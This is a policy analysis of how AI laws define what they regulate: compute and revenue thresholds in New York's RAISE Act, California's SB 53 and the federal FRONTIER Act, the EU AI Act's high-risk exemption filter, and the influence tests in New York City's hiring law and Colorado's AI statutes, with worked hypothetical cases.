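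The definition of distillation covered only "supervised" training, and only if the smaller model had similar or equivalent capabilities. It also excluded any model distilled from another distilled model, because the parent had to be a full-size frontier model.

In the 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act, legislators removed the cost test and the coverage of distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the amendments narrow the group of "large" developers who owe the additional duties. MultiState thinks that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both can be right, because the amended law adds a lower tier. Any company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, regardless of training cost. Under the version originally passed, a company whose training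 costs fell low enough would have had no duties.

Dropping distilled models from the definition of a frontier model probably matters most for the largest developers. They are still covered because of their biggest models, but their duties apply to frontier models, and a distilled model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations no longer counts as one. If someone steals its weights, the developer has no duty to report the theft. California's SB 53 has the same gap. It encourages developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models but does not require them to, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

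One reason to leave distillation out is that a company may not know which model produced the text it trained on. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from its count partly because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Regulators would also have had to decide when two models had "similar or equivalent" capabilities.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue measures whether a company can afford compliance. Accountants already calculate it, and it's hard to hide. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report on the risks of using their models internally. Smaller ones only have to produce incident reports and a short transparency report, which lists things like the release date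 and intended uses.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a revenue threshold covers companies late. A company can train a frontier model two years before it sells much. If its revenue passes $500 million in March, it doesn't count as a large developer until the following January.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on AI development, including training, security and evaluation, over the previous 36 months, with the period updated every month. The bill has three tiers, and a developer must meet every test for its tier.

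| FRONTIER Act tier | Computing | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | None required | None required | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published framework, yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

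The FRONTIER Act's middle tier covers some companies that California's SB 53 does not count as large, and leaves out others that it does. A lab with annual revenue of $100 million that has spent $2 billion on AI is large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. A company with annual revenue of $600 million that trained one frontier model and spent $800 million on AI over three years is large only under SB 53.

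All three texts add in the revenue of affiliates, so that a rich company cannot stay under the threshold by putting its AI work in a poor subsidiary. In New York, an affiliate is a company that controls, or shares an owner with, the developer "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent company that owns a lab directly is not its affiliate, so its revenue would not count. This is probably a drafting mistake that a committee could fix in one line, but it could put a lab with a very rich parent in the lowest tier.

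### Who can change the numbers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide only whether an increase is warranted. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold to cover only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations. If 3 × 10^25 operations became enough to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that model.

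The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office does say the power is to "increase" the thresholds, so the sponsors disclosed it. A one-way power also assures small companies that a regulator won't extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold to keep up with the state of the art. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, starting by January 2027, which the Legislature can ignore. New York's new office can recommend changes to the law in the yearly reports it must produce from 2028.

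### Two developers under six texts

Suppose Lab A has no revenue, has spent $2 billion on AI in the past three years and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Company B has revenue of $20 billion a year. The largest model it has trained took 4 × 10^25 operations and was distilled from another company's frontier model. Neither has affiliates, and both offer their models in Europe, California and New York. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, Lab A's training run cost $300 million and Company B's cost $40 million.

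| Text | Lab A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered, heaviest tier | Covered, heaviest tier |
| SB 1047, enrolled text (vetoed) | Covered, all duties | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Covered, all duties | Not covered; its model counts, but it has spent less than $100 million |
| SB 53 | Covered, lighter tier | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Covered, lighter tier | Not covered |
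| FRONTIER Act | Covered, lowest of three tiers | Not covered |

New York's amendments moved Lab A from full duties to the lightest ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lab A has spent twice what the middle tier requires, but it stays in the lowest tier because it sells nothing. It would move up if it sold a little over $50 million of services in three years. If it used its model only for its own research, it could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier, although the government could still issue an emergency order against it. The EU's model duties would not apply to Lab A in that case, because they depend on placing a model on the European market. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training.

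No US text covers Company B, and its $20 billion in revenue makes no difference because revenue matters only above 10^26 operations. The RAISE Act as passed came closest to covering it. Company B's model would have counted as a frontier model, and two more like it would have raised the company's spending to $120 million, making it a large developer. This result depends on the assumed training cost, and Company B would have been covered from the start if the model had cost $110 million to train.

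### How many models and developers

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) said that "a handful of companies" made models with systemic risk, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, from twelve developers including Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Huawei, and could not rule out that another 22 were also above that level. Fewer models may owe the full duties, because some may not be on the European market and providers may contest the classification.

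The US threshold covered far fewer. Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but an error of 2.2 times would be enough to put it over the threshold. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders therefore could not be sure whether OpenAI and Google, two of the leading developers, had crossed the threshold that California was about to enact. New York's law will help from 2027, because large frontier developers must file disclosure statements and the state must publish a list of them. SB 53 does not provide for such a list.

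In spring 2025 researchers published two forecasts of how many models will pass each threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives 90 percent intervals, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives low, middle and high scenarios.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
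| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats later versions of a model as the same one, so the number a regulator must handle could be higher. In its middle scenario, only about 11 of the models published in 2030 would have at least a tenth of the compute of that year's largest. Most models above 10^26 would by then be well behind the leaders. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold.

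Whether a threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced developers has to rise with the frontier. But if the aim is to prevent mass casualties, a model that could help make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, even though better models will exist. Defenders may have improved by then, but a regulator would need evidence of that before exempting older models.

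### Sparing small developers

The usual argument for size tests is that compliance has fixed costs. A framework, an audit and a legal team cost a company with thirty employees nearly as much as one with thirty thousand, so equal duties favor the biggest companies. A small agency can also supervise ten developers better than a hundred. The Commission made a similar choice when it set 10^23 operations as its indicator of a general-purpose model. It dropped several smaller models that its consultation draft had listed as examples, because academics and non-profits had trained them for research.

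The main reply is that the compute threshold already exempts university groups and ordinary start-ups, since none of them will reach 10^26 operations by accident if that much compute costs $100 million. The revenue test therefore mostly helps companies that can raise a great deal of money but have not yet sold much. Lab A could hire a safety team for a small fraction of its $2 billion, and having no customers does not make its model safer.

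This reply will get weaker as computing gets cheaper. If the same training run one day costs $5 million, small companies will pass the threshold of 10^26 operations and a second size test will be useful. The lighter tier in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act suits that situation better than a cost test, because the state would still receive incident reports from those companies.

A spending test would cover Lab A more directly. If the FRONTIER Act required either $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending, Lab A would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. But this would also cover a company that earned $60 million and spent $150 million over three years, which is much closer to the start-up that drafters want to spare. Using the spending test alone for the middle tier would cover Lab A and leave that company out.

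## Reading the definition of a regulated system: "high-risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems depend on what a system is for, not on computing power or revenue. A two-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants can have a high-risk system, while a large company whose software writes advertising copy does not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. A paragraph that negotiators added in 2023 lets some providers take their own systems out of the high-risk class.

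### From an automatic rule to a filter

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Article 6(2) covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The employment area, for example, includes recruiting and selecting people.

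In the Commission's April 2021 proposal, the second route had a single step. A system was high-risk if its intended use was on the list.

The Council's December 2022 position added an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. In June 2023 Parliament proposed treating a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. Under Parliament's text, a provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the national regulator, which would have had three months to object.

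In the trilogue that followed, negotiators turned these two filters into specific exemptions. Parliament's legal office warned that year that letting developers classify their own systems conflicted with the act's aim and with legal certainty. Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reports that the leading members of Parliament kept a revised version of the filter anyway. Systems that profile people stayed high-risk, and regulators gained the power to reassess a system and fine a provider for misclassifying it. The final act has the same structure but omits the advance notice that Parliament had wanted.

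The change is in Article 6(3), in the body of the act. A reader who compared only the two versions of Annex III would miss it, because both list recruitment.

### What Article 6(3) exempts

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reproduces the enacted wording. Under it, a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

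| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, with proper human review before anyone changes them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
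| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that a final version is expected by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the act.

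The European Commission reads the Act as saying that a system that meets one of the conditions may leave the high-risk class even though "certain risks might remain". The provider does not also have to show that the system is safe. To compensate, the Commission wants regulators to read each condition narrowly and in light of the Act's wording on materially influencing a decision.

A system that profiles people cannot use the filter, whichever condition it meets. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behavior. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do well in a job is. Many of the uses in Annex III consist of evaluating people, so this rule keeps many of the most consequential systems in the high-risk class. The guidelines also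 apply the rule to systems that profile employees. In one example, software that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies would normally qualify for the filter, but it stays high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Before selling the system, a provider that uses the filter must write down the system's intended purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why there is no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give this assessment to regulators if they ask. Nobody has to approve the assessment, but a regulator that disagrees with it can order the provider to comply with the full rules, and can fine the provider for misclassifying the system to avoid them.

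### One hiring tool under both texts

Suppose a company called Birch sells recruitment software to employers. The 2021 draft listed systems for "recruitment or selection" and gave screening and filtering applications as an example. The table compares a plain reading of that text with the final act as the European Commission interprets it in the draft guidelines. The first row describes the simplest version of the software. Each later row changes one feature, except the last, which describes a different tool made for job applicants.

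| What Birch's tool does | 2021 draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts details from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | High-risk | Exempt |
| Also books interviews | High-risk | Exempt |
| Also checks professional licenses against official registers | High-risk | Exempt |
| Also produces a shortlist of candidates who match the recruiter's criteria | High-risk | High-risk |
| Same, but a recruiter reviews every shortlist | High-risk | High-risk |
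| Same, but the shortlisting runs in a separate module | High-risk | High-risk |
| Matches vacancies to an applicant, who alone sees the results | Probably not listed | Not listed |

The tool becomes high-risk when it starts producing shortlists. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt it, since the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with a high-risk system. Splitting the tool in two does not exempt it either, because the Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

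But a searchable database differs little from a shortlist. In the Commission's example of a high-risk sourcing tool, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and the system returns matching profiles. A recruiter who searches Birch's database for "Java" and "five years" also gets a list of names. The distinction seems to be that a database retrieves records while a sourcing tool evaluates candidates' fit, but a search function that sorts results by relevance does some of both. Birch would have to decide for itself which of the two its product was.

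Small changes to other features can also determine whether a tool is high-risk. If a recruiter specifies the skills a job requires and the tool only writes the advertisement, the tool is exempt. If the tool chooses the required skills from a rough description of the job, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

Birch could also replace its trained model with a fixed table of points, such as five for a degree and three for each year of experience, and reject everyone who scores below 20. The act would then apply only if the table met the definition of an "AI system", which also changed between drafts. The 2021 proposal covered software developed with any technique on a list that included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. The Council's 2022 text dropped the statistical methods, and Parliament's 2023 text dropped the list. The final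 definition, which the European Commission quotes in its chapter on general principles, covers a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A recital to the act excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Birch's points table might have counted as a logic-based method in 2021, but it would probably fall outside the final act, even though it would still reject applicants.

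There is a good reason for this carve-out in the definition, since a list of techniques would have gone out of date and could have covered ordinary statistical software. Rejected applicants could still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the AI Act.

### Who decides what a system is for

Both drafts and the final act classify a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, a sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude a use that the provider's examples or product positioning promote. Otherwise, providers could easily avoid the high-risk list. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system will be classified as high-risk.

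An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants can also become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties, but this protects applicants only if someone discovers how the employer is using the chatbot.

### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (March 2023) tested this estimate on 106 systems from a public library, covering ten business functions such as marketing, production and human resources. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, worked with several partner companies to turn the draft rules into four questions about each system: whether it was AI under the act, whether the act applied to it, whether it was prohibited and whether it was high-risk.

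| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, depending on how regulators resolved the unclear cases. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and the tenth was unclear, while 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. The library's examples were publicly available and chosen at random, for illustration, so the percentages are weak evidence about the whole market. The share of unclear cases is more useful, because it shows that people who had studied the drafts closely still could not classify two systems in five.

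The European Commission's draft 2026 guidelines now explain some of the terms that appliedAI was unsure about. appliedAI could not tell whether a company legally required to look for money laundering does so "on behalf of" the police, which could make its software high-risk. Under the draft, the company acts on its own behalf. appliedAI was also unsure what counted as allocating tasks to workers. Under the draft, assigning deliveries by distance is generally not on the list of high-risk uses, but withholding delivery slots from couriers with low acceptance rates is.

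A larger study from 2026, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. The researchers collected descriptions from the companies' websites, classified them with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They could not classify 69 startups. Of the other 559 startups, 142 (25.4 percent) had at least one high-risk use, 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 270 were low-risk.

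The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate does not hold for German startups. But the Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted each startup by its riskiest product. With about four uses per startup, the share of uses that are high-risk could be well below 25 percent. The institute also recommended delaying the high-risk duties, so it had a policy position to support.

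Neither study shows how many systems the filter exempts. The 2026 researchers left out Article 6(3) because there was no guidance on it at the time, and appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* gives a similar warning about the 2023 results. Applying the filter would have moved some high-risk systems to the low-risk group, but probably few of those that score or rank people. The first real count will have to come from the EU database, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

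### The argument over the filter

Defenders of the filter point to tools like interview schedulers. The European Commission calls the filter a way to ensure "case-specific proportionality" and gives the example of software that emails applicants to confirm that their application has arrived, using the right name and pronouns. Under the 2021 text, such software could have been subject to the same requirements as a system that decides who gets an interview. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites an estimate, made for the Commission's impact assessment, that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. Few companies would pay that for an email tool, and applicants would gain almost nothing from the compliance work.

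Opponents mainly object that the company subject to the law decides whether the law applies to it. Amnesty and 117 other organizations made this complaint during the final negotiations, in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They expected that countries would interpret the exemptions differently, that regulators would lack the staff to check providers' assessments, and that careless developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones. They asked legislators to restore the Commission's original text.

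Restoring it would have brought the email tool back into the high-risk class, a problem the statement does not address. Legislators could instead have narrowed the list itself, for example to systems that score, rank or filter applicants, and left providers no discretion. Or they could have kept Parliament's notification procedure, under which a regulator would at least have received the provider's reasoning before the system had been on sale for long. That would have taken regulators time, and an understaffed office might have let most notifications pass unread.

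On paper, the rule on profiling addresses much of the objection, because a company cannot lawfully exempt a tool that predicts which applicants will succeed. The remaining danger is that companies will misclassify their systems, by mistake or on purpose, without anyone noticing. *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), a blog post by Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, points out that a provider leaves a record if it admits its system is on the list and then uses the filter, but leaves none if it claims the system was never on the list, so the more aggressive claim is also less visible.

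### The fight over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove most of that record too. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, would have ended the duty to register systems that use the filter. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and give it to regulators on request. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by the digital rights network EDRi and several allies, points out that regulators might not have known which providers to ask.

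Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion of the registration duty in the trilogue, and the agreed text of May 2026 keeps it. A recital in that text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability but also calls for simpler requirements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the adopted law follows this compromise.

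According to EDRi, providers filing the simpler entry no longer have to publish their reasons for exempting a system or the countries where they sell it. A trade union in Poland could find Birch's tool in the database, but the entry would not show whether Polish employers can buy it or why Birch thinks it is exempt. A regulator could still demand the full assessment. Modulos notes that the public cannot see the entries for biometrics, policing and migration.

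On this point, the final text is a modest loss for transparency compared with the act as adopted in 2024, though it would look like a gain if compared only with the Commission's 2025 proposal.

### The narrower "safety component"

The Omnibus also changed the first route into the high-risk class, which covers products. AI built into a product such as an elevator or a toy is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Apart from a separate exemption for machinery, the main change is to the definition of "safety component".

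Under the 2024 act, a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. According to the Council of the European Union's text, this definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked covering too much. Under the new wording, a component meets the safety-function test only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The new wording also excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimization, service efficiency, automation, convenience or non-safety quality control.

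EDRi acknowledges that the second test remains, which limits how much the change weakens the definition. Modulos cites an example from the Commission's draft guidelines on products, in which software controls the timing of an elevator's doors. The provider sells the software to save time, but its failure could injure a passenger, so it should still qualify under the new definition.

A harder case would be software that monitors an elevator for signs of wear and schedules repairs. Suppose the provider describes it purely as a way to make servicing more efficient, and the elevator's brakes would hold even if the software missed a fault. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that the software served a safety function whatever the provider called it. Now the provider's stated purpose counts for more, and if the regulator cannot show that the software was also meant for safety,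 it has to prove that a failure would endanger somebody. The backup brakes make that difficult. In 2023, appliedAI listed as unclear whether AI with a safety-critical job is still a safety component when other measures would prevent the harm.

The negotiators openly listed "narrowing down" the meaning of "safety component" among the results of the deal in their announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reproduces.

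## Testing how much a system must influence a decision: New York City and Colorado

The EU's high-risk filter exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision. New York City and Colorado put a similar test in their definitions, so their laws cover a tool only if it influences a decision about a person strongly enough. The company using the tool is the first to judge whether it does, and outsiders can rarely check that judgment because they cannot see how much weight the company gave a score. A company that thinks its tool has too little influence will conclude that it has no duties under the law, so the definition works as an exemption.

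### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

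The table shows how the description of a covered tool changed.

| Text | What makes a tool count |
|---|---|
| Bill as introduced, early 2020 | It automatically filters candidates to establish preferred ones |
| Law, 2021 | Its score, classification or recommendation serves "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" |
| Proposed rule, September 2022 | Its output is the only factor, outweighs every other criterion, or serves to "overrule or modify" a conclusion based on other factors |
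| Final rule, April 2023 | The same, without "or modify" |

The first bill, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), made the sellers of hiring tools responsible for the audits. Civil rights groups thought its definition was too narrow. Speaking for the New York Civil Liberties Union, Daniel Schwarz told the council that it would miss tools that employers built for themselves, and tools that rejected or rated people without picking a favorite (*Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, 2020). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and eleven other groups wrote to the sponsor, suggesting that the bill cover any system meant to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about employment (*Int. 1894-2020*, 2020).

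The enacted text, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, met several of these objections. It moved the main duties to employers, which extended the law to tools they had built themselves, and it required an independent auditor. It also covered scores that only help a person decide, but the help had to be "substantial", a word the council left undefined. The first bill would have required testing against the city's whole discrimination code, including age and disability, while the law requires tests only for sex, race and ethnicity.

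The city's consumer protection department then defined "substantially assist or replace" by regulation. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by an AI score worth 40 percent, an interview worth 30 and references worth 30. The rule covers the AI score because it outweighs each of the other factors. If the employer changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33, the rule no longer covers it, although the score can still decide who gets the job. An employer could also buy scores from two vendors, give each 30 percent and the interview 40, and need no audit for either, although software would supply 60 percent of the total.

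The rule is stricter about early screening. In one of its examples, an employer that uses a tool to screen resumes and schedule interviews must have the tool audited, even though it does not make the final hiring decision.

Dropping "or modify" narrowed the rule a little further. The September 2022 proposal, quoted in National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, would have covered an employer that moved an applicant from first to third place because of a score. Under the final rule, the score must overrule the earlier conclusion, so moving someone down two places may not count. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists a change to the definition of a covered tool among its December 2022 revisions and gives the reason as "greater focus".

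The department did not give employers everything they wanted. One public comment on the proposal (posted by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022) asked the department to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the covered techniques, but the final rule kept both terms and widened their definition.

Most of the narrowing came after the law, in the rule. Anyone who compared only the bill and the law would conclude that the council had mostly strengthened the text. A reader checking a bill that leaves a key phrase undefined therefore also needs to check the regulations that follow it.

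### What researchers and auditors found

In the fall of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that Local Law 144 requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

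The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence to count. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where the students did not find it. Others may have broken the law, either because they had never heard of it or because they paid for an audit and kept it private. The students could not tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": the public can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't.

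The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that answer. Two employers could use the same software and give different answers because one relied more on its score.

Publishing an audit can also expose an employer to a lawsuit. US regulators often treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. Only nine of 386 such ratios in the published audits were below that threshold. That may be because the tools were fair, but in a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The sample was limited largely to employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students never submitted applications, so they missed notices sent to applicants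 by email.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff phoned the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

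Better reviews of published audits would not catch employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, because those employers have published nothing to review. Complaints are unlikely to reveal them either, since applicants who received no notice usually do not know that software scored their applications.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated AI in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It covered a system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The definition expressly included any AI-generated content about a person that was used as a basis for the decision.

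The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the output could change the decision. The 2026 definition also excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

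The new definition of consequential decisions also drops legal services, which were on the 2024 list. A general-purpose chatbot now falls outside the law if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The law does not specify whether the chatbot's maker must enforce the policy.

The duties changed more. The table compares the two laws as they apply to a "deployer", a business that uses a covered system.

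| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, a risk-management program, impact assessments and annual reviews | None of these; other discrimination law still applies |
| Before a decision | Notice to the person affected, plus a public summary | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After a refusal | Correction and appeal rights | Explanation within 30 days; correction; human review if "commercially reasonable" |
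| Violations | Attorney general enforces | Same, usually with 60 days to correct a violation, until 2030 |

The new law is stricter on some points. It defines meaningful human review as involving a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply accept the system's answer. It also voids contract clauses in which a software vendor or its customer shifts liability for its own discrimination to the other (Holland & Knight, 2026).

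The 60-day right to correct a violation works better for some violations than others. A landlord who forgets to post a notice can easily put one up in that time. But if a landlord rejects an applicant in March without the required explanation and the attorney general sends a notice of violation in June, the landlord may avoid a penalty by sending the explanation in July, after someone else has moved into the apartment. The attorney general doesn't have to allow the 60 days if the violation can't be corrected, or if it was knowing or repeated.

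Lawyers disagree about whether Colorado's 2026 law has fewer exemptions than the 2024 law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that it eliminated the conditional exemptions for federally regulated companies and so covers many more businesses. This is true for banks, which the 2024 law treated as compliant if their regulators had suitable rules. The 2024 law also exempted many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties, while the 2026 law has no size test. But the 2026 law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules. It also exempts hospitals and other organizations covered by federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, except in employment decisions. Lenders can meet the notice duty with the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those contain the same information.

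### The delays and the lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They failed to agree in the 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, proposed a thirteen-page rewrite. According to *Colorado’s AI Act* (Simon, 2025), the rewrite collapsed in a dispute over whether developers and deployers should share liability. Rodriguez replaced the bill's whole text with a provision delaying the law's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

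Polis then convened a working group, which published a draft in March 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 law. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection clause because developers would have to consider race or sex to reduce bias, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revisions to Landmark AI Regulations* (2026). Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement. A federal court blocked it on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

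Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May and passed it on 9 May. The lawsuit probably made them more eager to replace the old law, but it does not explain why they narrowed the duties. The working group had published its draft before xAI sued, and Newsline found the bill virtually identical to that draft except for the right to correct violations. The legislature shortened the correction period from up to 90 days to 60 and ended the right in 2030, making the bill stricter than the draft.

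### One tenant score under three wordings

Suppose a company called Cedar sells software that reads a rental applicant's credit and eviction records and produces a score from 0 to 100. A landlord in Denver could use it in several ways. New York City's law covers only employment, so the table shows what would happen if its rule applied to housing.

| How the landlord uses Cedar's software | New York City's final rule | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
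|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Counts the score as 30 percent, with income at 40 and references at 30 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approves the applicant, then asks for a larger deposit because of the score | Probably not covered | Covered | Depends on whether the deposit limits access to the apartment |
| Consults the score, but would have decided the same without it | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
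| Gets a written summary of the records, with no score | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered, unless it contains an inference that affects the decision |

New York City's wording covers the fewest of these uses. The city's 2022 proposal would also have covered the larger deposit, because the score modified a conclusion based on other factors.

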